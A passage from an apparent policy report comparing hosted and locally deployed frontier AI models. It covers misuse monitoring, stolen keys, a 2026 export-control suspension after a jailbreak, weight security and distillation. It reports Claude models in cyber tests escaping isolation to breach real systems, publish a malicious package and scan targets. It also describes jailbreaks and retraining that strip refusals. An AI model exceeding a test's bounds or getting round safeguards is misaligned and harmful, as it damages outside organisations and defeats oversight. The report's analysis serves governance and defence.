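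Stored logs can also reveal when agents exceed their instructions. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems. The review found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems from tests that Anthropic had meant to isolate. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic had the records before OpenAI's disclosure but found the incidents only when it reviewed them. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, writes that Anthropic has since reported a fourth case.

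Nearly all of this evidence comes from the providers, which choose the cases they publish and have an interest in showing that their monitoring works. Anthropic says it publishes notable and novel cases, which it does not consider typical. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of misused accounts that Anthropic missed.

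The published cases also provide little evidence about restricted models. None of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one attempt to copy a model through its outputs. Anthropic credits the safeguards on these models for the absence of malicious cyber activity. Good vetting could partly explain why none was found on Mythos, but so could misuse that went unnoticed.

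### Valid accounts in the wrong hands

A stolen key is especially useful to an attacker because the provider has already checked its owner. Anthropic found that criminals it links to the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen AI keys from companies they broke into, and had used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

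Anthropic could log requests in both cases, but the attackers still had weeks to work. Comparing new requests with a customer's usual ones should work well for a shop's help desk, but much less well for a penetration-testing firm, whose normal traffic consists of attacks on a changing list of networks. A thief using the firm's key might look like a tester with a new client. The firm could spot the difference by checking the targets against its contracts, so it makes sense for the provider to show the firm its own usage.

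Restricted models attract this kind of theft. One Russian-speaking criminal manipulated an AI vendor's automated testing system into exposing its keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the criminal wanted a pre-release Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes without success.

Members of a private online forum appear to have gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day in April when Anthropic announced its limited release, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). They used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later.

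Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the account fairly credible. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Its reference to "a report" suggests that it may have learned of the access from someone outside the company.

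The group reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. If so, a classifier looking for exploits would have had nothing to flag, even across many sessions. Sign-in records might have exposed the group, for example by showing one contractor's credentials in use from several places at once. Comparing the account's activity with the contractor's assigned work might also have exposed it. A provider that reviews only prompt content could miss a merely curious intruder, who could later become dangerous or pass the access on.

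### Misuse outside any one provider's log

Providers often cannot track an operation after its output leaves their service. Anthropic says it may see an influence campaign during preparation, but cannot see it once it is live and must rely on public reporting and data from other companies. Similarly, a provider needs a victim or another security company to tell it whether anyone used an exploit its model wrote.

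A patient misuser can also divide the work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their operations. If each provider handles only a harmless-looking part, no single log contains enough to raise suspicion, and a detector like Magnet would have an incomplete inventory at every company. Providers do share what they find. In the dating-app case, Anthropic passed details to the companies whose models had written short replies and generated pictures, but it could do so only after uncovering the operation itself.

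Providers can't see what a misuser does on a private copy of a model, even if they share information with each other. One China-based researcher used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare and connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could investigate the researcher's use of Claude, but any logs of the other model's use would have been on the researcher's side.

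## Withdrawing access and repairing safeguards after release

Suppose a developer's logs show a penetration-testing firm's account attacking a hospital network, although the firm applied for access to test retailers' websites. The firm may have a new client, someone may have stolen its key, or the model may have strayed outside the test on its own. The developer will usually start by asking the firm what happened. If the fault is in the model's safeguards, the developer may have to change the service for every customer. The table lists the developer's options from mildest to strongest, and shows how much of each would still work if the firm ran an ordinary copy of the model on its own computers, without controls such as the expiring licence keys that Shevlane described.

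| Response | What the developer can do as host | What is left if the model runs on the partner's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Query the partner | Ask about particular requests in the log | It can ask, but must rely on the partner's answer and any logs the partner hands over |
| Limit a feature | Withdraw tool use, relaxed refusals or zero data retention from one customer | It can ask the partner to change its own settings |
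| Block an account | Refuse the next request | It can end the contract and demand that the partner delete the model |
| Update a classifier | Screen every customer's next request with the new version | It can send the update, but the partner decides whether to install it |
| Replace the model version | Direct all requests to the new version | It can send new weights, but the old ones still work |
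| Shut the model down | Stop answering requests | It can stop supplying copies, but existing ones still work |

An honest firm with a local copy would answer the developer's question, install the update and delete the model if its contract required that, so the developer would mainly lose time, but a dishonest firm could ignore all of these requests.

Hosts can prepare some of the milder steps in advance. Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time, but still runs its classifiers and enforcement systems on their traffic and may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. A customer who misused the models could lose zero data retention but keep access to them.

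Some partners see the host's control as a danger. In 2026, Anthropic sued the US government after the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. At a hearing, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said the worry was that Anthropic might object to something the department was doing and alter the software so that it no longer worked as expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Hamilton was describing a possibility, but the access a developer needs to repair a classifier would also let it alter the software in this way.

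### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government order to suspend all access to them by foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

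The order was an export control. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any "foreign person". He included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

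Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had reported one. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

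Commerce based the order on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One covers emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

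The department had often sent private letters of this kind to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce also had not previously treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown points to three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software was not an export. Until June, a developer could reasonably have thought that hosting a model for foreign partners exposed it to less export regulation than sending them the weights.

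Anthropic disputed that the weakness justified a recall. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, removing Fable took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders can't compare its results with the government's evidence, which Anthropic said it had received only verbally as of 12 June.

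It also matters whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick this on 18 June in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), along with what criteria he would use for restoring access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, according to the administration, Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Unless the administration is right that Anthropic passed up a milder remedy, the government went straight to the strongest one.

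Mythos 5 became available again first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. About 100 US organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic already had vetted partners for Mythos, which probably made it easier to draw up a list, whereas Fable had users all over the world whose nationality Anthropic didn't know.

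On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to the Lutnick letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on the commercial clouds as quickly as possible. It was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, including those abroad.

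### What the repair fixed and what the shutdown cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Once Fable 5 was back, the classifier applied to every user, and no customer had to install anything. Foreign partners with their own copies might have waited a long time for the repair, because sending it to them would probably have required a licence under the same order.

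The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably innocent requests as a "safety margin", so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It had already made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The side effects of a central repair reach users as quickly as its benefits, so in July programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak could find more of their requests going to the weaker Opus 4.8.

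Anthropic didn't need to switch Fable off to repair it. A host can train a classifier while the model is running, then deploy it. Anthropic shut the model down because the order barred foreign users and the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. The case is therefore good evidence that hosting makes repairs easy to distribute, but weak evidence that making them requires a complete shutdown. A shutdown makes more sense if attackers are already causing serious harm and a repair would take weeks.

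The customers had no time to prepare. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Defenders also lost access to Mythos, so any hospital or power company using it to find flaws had to stop, although nobody had accused it of anything. Local copies would have let these organisations continue, but would also have kept working for criminals who stole them.

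The suspension prompted Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to start drafting a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposes scoring four things: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. The government hasn't agreed to be bound by such scores. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of models.

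### Commercial withdrawal and retirement

A developer can also withdraw a model without finding misuse. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, reported a planned cutoff of 12 November. That gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. OpenAI would supply no new models in the meantime.

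OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It cited Twitter, which had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and xAI, which Musk had acknowledged under oath had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both companies. If Cursor had held the weights, OpenAI would have had to ask SpaceX to delete them and trust it to do so.

Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and, on 2 December, announced a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, now gets more of OpenAI's models than before. Neither company has disclosed the financial terms, and Clubic notes that OpenAI hasn't explained its change of mind. The threat of withdrawal may have won OpenAI better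 terms. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep the revenue, which TechCrunch suggested without confirmation. For three months, Cursor's users didn't know whether the tool would keep OpenAI's models.

Retiring old model versions is less dramatic but affects more people in the long run. Developers eventually switch off old versions to free hardware for new ones. A hospital that has checked one version against its own patient records must then repeat the work for the replacement. A biologist who used a hosted model to rank candidate proteins can't rerun the ranking once the model is gone, and neither can a reviewer who doubts the result. Saved responses show what the model produced, but nobody can test whether it would produce the same thing again. A local copy, run with the same software and settings, avoids this problem.

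A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with the new classifier and more answers from Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned companies not to expect a simple return to business as usual. Anyone who had measured the model's debugging performance in its first three days would have had reason to measure it again.

### Protections that partners can negotiate

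Notice periods are the simplest protection against commercial withdrawal and retirement. How long a partner needs depends on how deeply it has built the model into its work. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February, he gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). During the notice period, the developer must keep serving a customer it may no longer trust. An emergency exception would let the developer act quickly, but a broad one would leave the partner with little protection. A notice clause in a contract with the developer also does not bind a government, as Legion found.

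A partner with a validated workflow may instead want a fixed version. In late November 2026, Anthropic still offered Fable 5 and 5.1 alongside 5.2. Keeping older versions available requires hardware, and the developer must maintain safeguards for every version, since an attacker will look for the weakest. The contract also needs to define what is fixed. If only the weights are fixed, the developer can still update the classifiers, and requests that used to work may fail. If the classifiers are fixed too, the developer can't patch a jailbreak for that partner without breaking the contract.

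A partner can add a second supplier without any concession from the first, but it must go through vetting twice and test its work on two models. Each developer can still act as quickly as before on its own service, but blocking a dishonest partner achieves less if that partner already has an account elsewhere. Two suppliers in the same country may also become unavailable at the same time. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that, in the same month as the Anthropic order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. A firm that had lost access to Fable could have moved to an older OpenAI model, but it might have had to wait for GPT-5.6.

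Some providers promise to resist government orders on their customers' behalf. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Microsoft can still block a misuser, so the promise reduces safety little unless the order is justified. But courts are slow compared with a shutdown. Commerce did not withdraw its June controls until a week after Legion sued.

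A local fallback works even if every hosted service stops. The partner could keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines and accept weaker results for a few weeks. The developer of the restricted model gives up no control over its own weights, but a customer it blocks for misuse can switch to a model that nobody outside monitors. RUSI expects orders like the June one to push other countries towards open-weight models and models of their own. If the partner kept a copy of the restricted model instead, the developer could not block, repair or shut down that copy, and nobody could recall it if it leaked.

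For the penetration-testing firm, a cheaper fallback may be an older hosted model from the same developer. Opus 4.8 kept running throughout the June suspension, and the developer could still monitor and block its users. An older model wouldn't help if the developer closed the firm's account by mistake during a client's test. The firm could ask for a named contact and a quick review after a closure, while the developer kept the right to block accounts before investigating. The firm would still lose some hours of work, but the developer could block accounts almost as quickly as before.

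## What changes when copies of the weights leave the developer

A copy of the weights gives the penetration-testing firm the model itself, rather than permission to use it through an account. If the firm can read the file, it can duplicate it, run the model without leaving any record outside its own network, and change the model by training it further. The developer can't recall the copy, because the firm may delete one file and keep another.

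In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the think tank RUSI. Meta lost control of the model even though it had chosen who received it, as a trusted-access programme does.

Monitoring all use of a model also requires knowing about every running copy, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. They are writing about treaties between states, but a developer that sends copies to partners faces the same problem.

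### How well developers protect the weights

Thieves want weights because running a model costs far less than training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

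RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee to taking over the building by military force. It then defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. People still use this scale when discussing weight security.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | An example of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Controls on who can reach sensitive files, and a record of who did |
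| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Tracking of every copy on the organisation's network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

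Each of RAND's security levels (SLs) includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND said a model also needs protection on partners' premises, and it listed less secure extra copies among the 38 routes to theft. If the developer protects its own copy at SL3 and the penetration-testing firm protects another at SL2, a criminal syndicate will probably target the firm's copy. The firm's administrators would also gain access to the weights, and some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most.

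Developers describe the attackers they prepare for but don't publicly state which RAND level they meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. The ASL-3 standard sounds close to RAND's SL3, but the paper criticises Anthropic for setting no numerical threshold that would let anyone check.

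Outside estimates of developers' security are similar but rough. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies broadly at SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a member of the SL5 Task Force gave a personal estimate that most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If either is right, a determined state could probably steal weights from the developer's own buildings, so hosting protects mainly against weaker attackers.

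RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Machines with direct access to the weights would be grouped into "weight enclaves", each in a single building and on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if every other protection failed.

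Such a limit could slow theft while leaving enough capacity for normal use. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy them in under three hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying them would take about 116 days, but the line could still carry about sixteen 1,000-word answers every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether these limits would stop thieves without hampering legitimate users. On a partner's premises, the partner controls the cables and disks, so a limit there would do little to stop a dishonest partner unless the weights were also encrypted.

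The draft covers training and internal use, and its rule against outside connections would prohibit a service that partners reach over the internet. RAND also thought that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some partners may therefore protect a copy of the weights better than the developer can protect a hosted service. This is plausible for Los Alamos, which runs o3 on a classified network, but not for a small penetration-testing firm.

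### How the risk grows with the number of sites

Even if every partner guards its copy well, the chance that at least one loses the weights grows with the number of partners. If each of *n* sites independently has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that all of them keep their copies safe is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

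| Sites with a copy | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Chance of at least one loss in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

To bring the yearly risk across 50 sites back down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the risk at each site from 1% to about 0.02%. One careless partner with a 20% risk at its site would raise the chance of at least one loss in a year from 39% to 51%, even if the other 49 sites stayed at 1%.

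In practice, the sites aren't independent. They may run the same software, or one contractor may maintain several of them, so a single flaw or bribed technician could expose many copies at once. If all 50 sites always lost their copies together, the chance of any loss would be 1%, the same as for one site. For sites that share some software and staff, the chance is between 1% and 39%, assuming each site's own risk is still 1%. That risk may be higher, since an attacker has more reason to look for a flaw that exposes 50 sites.

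A developer that hosts a model in several data centres and on other companies' clouds already has more than one site to defend. Local deployment adds at least one more site for each partner, usually with a different security team.

### Removing safeguards by further training

Some safeguards aren't in the weights. Fable 5's classifiers are separate systems that Anthropic runs around the model, so a thief who took only the weights would avoid the classifiers without having to alter the model. If the limits that separate the public Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5 consist mostly of classifiers, Fable 5's weights would be almost as useful to a criminal as Mythos 5's.

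Learned refusals are copied with the weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning efficiently undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They also describe WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared the same year. Its creator used the open model GPT-J 6B and claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware. That claim was also an advertisement, and WormGPT is better evidence that criminals want to adapt open models than that they can break strong safeguards.

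Both examples are old and involve models far weaker than today's. More recently, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6, which had completed hardly any advanced cybersecurity requests, and the retrained model completed nearly all of them. OpenAI has better data and more skilled staff than most thieves, and the retraining may also have taught the model new skills, so we can't infer from this result what a criminal could do with a stolen copy, or how much it would cost. But the result suggests that a model's refusals are weak evidence of what it would do after retraining.

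A developer can instead filter the training data to remove material on, for example, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold such knowledge but doesn't remove it, so an attacker only has to undo that training. With filtered data, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, through further training or by putting documents into the prompt. That should stop a novice more reliably than a state laboratory, which may already have the documents and people who understand them. The 2023 results on refusals can't show how long filtering would hold out against a skilled attacker.

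Filtering also helps less in cybersecurity. A penetration tester wants a model for its knowledge of how to exploit software flaws, so a model without that knowledge would be of little use. A drug company, by contrast, may be content with a model that has no knowledge of how to enhance viruses, as long as the company's own research doesn't involve viruses.

Partners have their own reason to worry about alteration, because an intruder who can change the weights on a partner's server could train the model to overlook a particular kind of flaw. The partner might then tell its clients that their networks were safe. The change would affect everyone who used that copy afterwards, which Hurel and colleagues contrast with a jailbreak, whose effect ends with the session. An intruder at the developer could alter a hosted model in the same way and would reach many more users, but the developer would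 have only one official version to check.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Other developers can copy much of a hosted model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, so that the new model learns to give similar answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

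In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce legitimately. A monitor that looks at one account at a time could easily miss such a campaign, for the same reason that it misses a cyberattack spread over many accounts.

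The figures come from Anthropic and measure how much the companies queried its models, which doesn't show how much the companies' own models learned. Fortune (2026) reported the accusations in the context of distillation being standard industry practice. Anthropic's complaint was that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions.

The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said K3 came close to Fable's performance. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, responded that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded". Kratsios also said Moonshot had built an internal platform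 to switch quickly between ways of reaching American models and avoid detection, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

The public evidence is suggestive at best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, but gave no details. The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's outputs could cause this, but so could training on public web pages that contain conversations with Claude.

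Fable 5 is unlikely to account for most of K3's ability, because the June suspension meant it had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only late in K3's development. Older Claude models may have contributed more. Anthropic attributed to Moonshot over 3.4 million of the exchanges it reported in February, according to The Insider.

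*DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, published in Transformer, observes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. In an April cable quoted by The Standard, the US State Department said that distilled models are cheap and can appear to match the originals on some tests, but fall short of them overall. The cable predates K3 and describes distillation in general. The Insider reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, including programming, but those results don't rule out weaknesses elsewhere.

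A company that distils a dual-use model can train only on the answers it receives. Fable's classifiers block exploit generation, so a company that distilled Fable would collect plenty of ordinary programming but few working exploits. Its model might still be good at finding flaws, because the underlying skills overlap. The risk would be greater if the company got into a programme such as Daybreak Red, where the model answers requests for exploits.

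Distillation is also much harder than using stolen weights. The imitator has to collect the original model's answers without getting caught, then pay for the chips and staff to train its own model. A thief with the weights already has the original and needs only enough hardware to run it. But if the imitator releases its model openly, as Moonshot promised to do with K3, everyone else can skip that work too.

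Hosting at least gives the developer a chance to notice and interrupt the copying. Anthropic could count the exchanges because they had passed through its own service. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about attempts to copy their models. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) suggests that the effort could lead to more limited model releases. Local deployment exposes the weights and also makes distillation easier, because a partner with a local copy could generate as many training examples as its hardware allowed, with no quota and no record at the developer.

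Rivals can also get ahead by learning how the developer built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways this knowledge can leak and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The developer has to guard against these leaks wherever its partners run the model.

### What each kind of access exposes

Hurel and colleagues compared these risks in a matrix covering several kinds of access, from sending queries to operating the hardware. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly. The table gives the ratings most relevant to hosting and local deployment. A dash means the matrix has no rating.

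| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Alteration | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after it should have ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals, including weights | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Reach the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

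The first row describes ordinary hosted access. It is rated "medium" for theft because an outsider can distill the model, while access to read the weights is rated "high" because the outsider can copy them exactly. A partner with an unprotected local copy has the access in all four rows, since it can query, read and change the model on hardware it controls.

Queries are rated "high" for getting round safeguards because people usually attempt jailbreaks by sending prompts. The rating doesn't mean that a hosted model is easier to misuse than a local one, since someone who can retrain the model has less need of a jailbreak.

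The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft or misuse. They draw on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and the paper, which Google supported, describes them as indicative. They concern outside evaluators who test closed models, usually for a limited time and under contract. A commercial partner that keeps a copy for years on a server many employees can reach probably runs a higher risk of accidental exposure than an evaluator.

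Changing a model is rated only "medium" for theft because an outsider can do it without receiving the file. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a hosted service, in which the partner uploads examples and the developer trains and keeps the adapted version. The penetration-testing firm could then get a model suited to its tools and report style, and the developer would have no extra site to defend. However, the firm would have to upload its past reports, which describe its clients' weaknesses in detail.

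## What logging costs partners, and designs that leave the logs with them

A criminal could use the log of a penetration tester's work with a hosted model to break into the networks of the tester's clients. The log may even contain working exploits for flaws the clients haven't patched. Deleting it after 30 days helps only partly, because the log is most dangerous before the clients fix the flaws, and fixing them can take weeks.

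Other partners have different secrets. A drug company's prompts may include unpublished, unpatented protein sequences, and a hospital's may include medical records. A law firm's may include privileged communications with clients, which the firm can normally refuse to disclose in court.

### Who could read a stored log

The most obvious risk is that the developer's staff could read a partner's logs. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a customer's retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags the content. A tamper-proof log records every access.

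These rules probably protect an accountancy firm better than a penetration-testing firm. Classifiers flag exploits, so reviewers are more likely to see a tester's prompts than an accountant's, and the flagged prompts often describe a client's security flaws. Anthropic may also keep flagged data for longer than 30 days.

A thief who broke into the developer's log store could get many customers' secrets at once. Eligible Anthropic customers can add encryption keys they manage themselves. This would stop a thief who copied only the encrypted files, but not one who took over a service with permission to decrypt them. Thieves might get in through contractors, as forum members apparently did when they gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April.

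Courts can make a developer keep logs it had promised to delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order also covered data from ordinary API customers, who had nothing to do with the case. It didn't affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had not stored their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep some logs it had already saved.

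Storing logs in the partner's own country only partly protects them from foreign governments. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if it is stored abroad. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but processes requests locally in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Japanese firm can have OpenAI store its prompts in Japan, but OpenAI may still process and temporarily hold them elsewhere. If an Amazon Bedrock customer lets AWS spread requests across regions, AWS stores any prompts it retains in the region that handled the request.

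Keeping a log may break promises the partner has made to its own clients, even if nobody ever reads the log. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies said that adding another trusted data vendor means notifying all their customers and updating contracts. A penetration-testing firm with 200 clients might have to discuss the change with each of them, and any client could refuse.

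### What zero data retention covers

ZDR removes most of these risks by leaving the developer with nothing to read, lose or hand over. But it is only one of two controls OpenAI offers approved customers to keep prompts and responses out of its abuse-monitoring logs. The other, Modified Abuse Monitoring, still allows features that need to save data. ZDR also turns off the option to save responses, even if the customer's software requests it.

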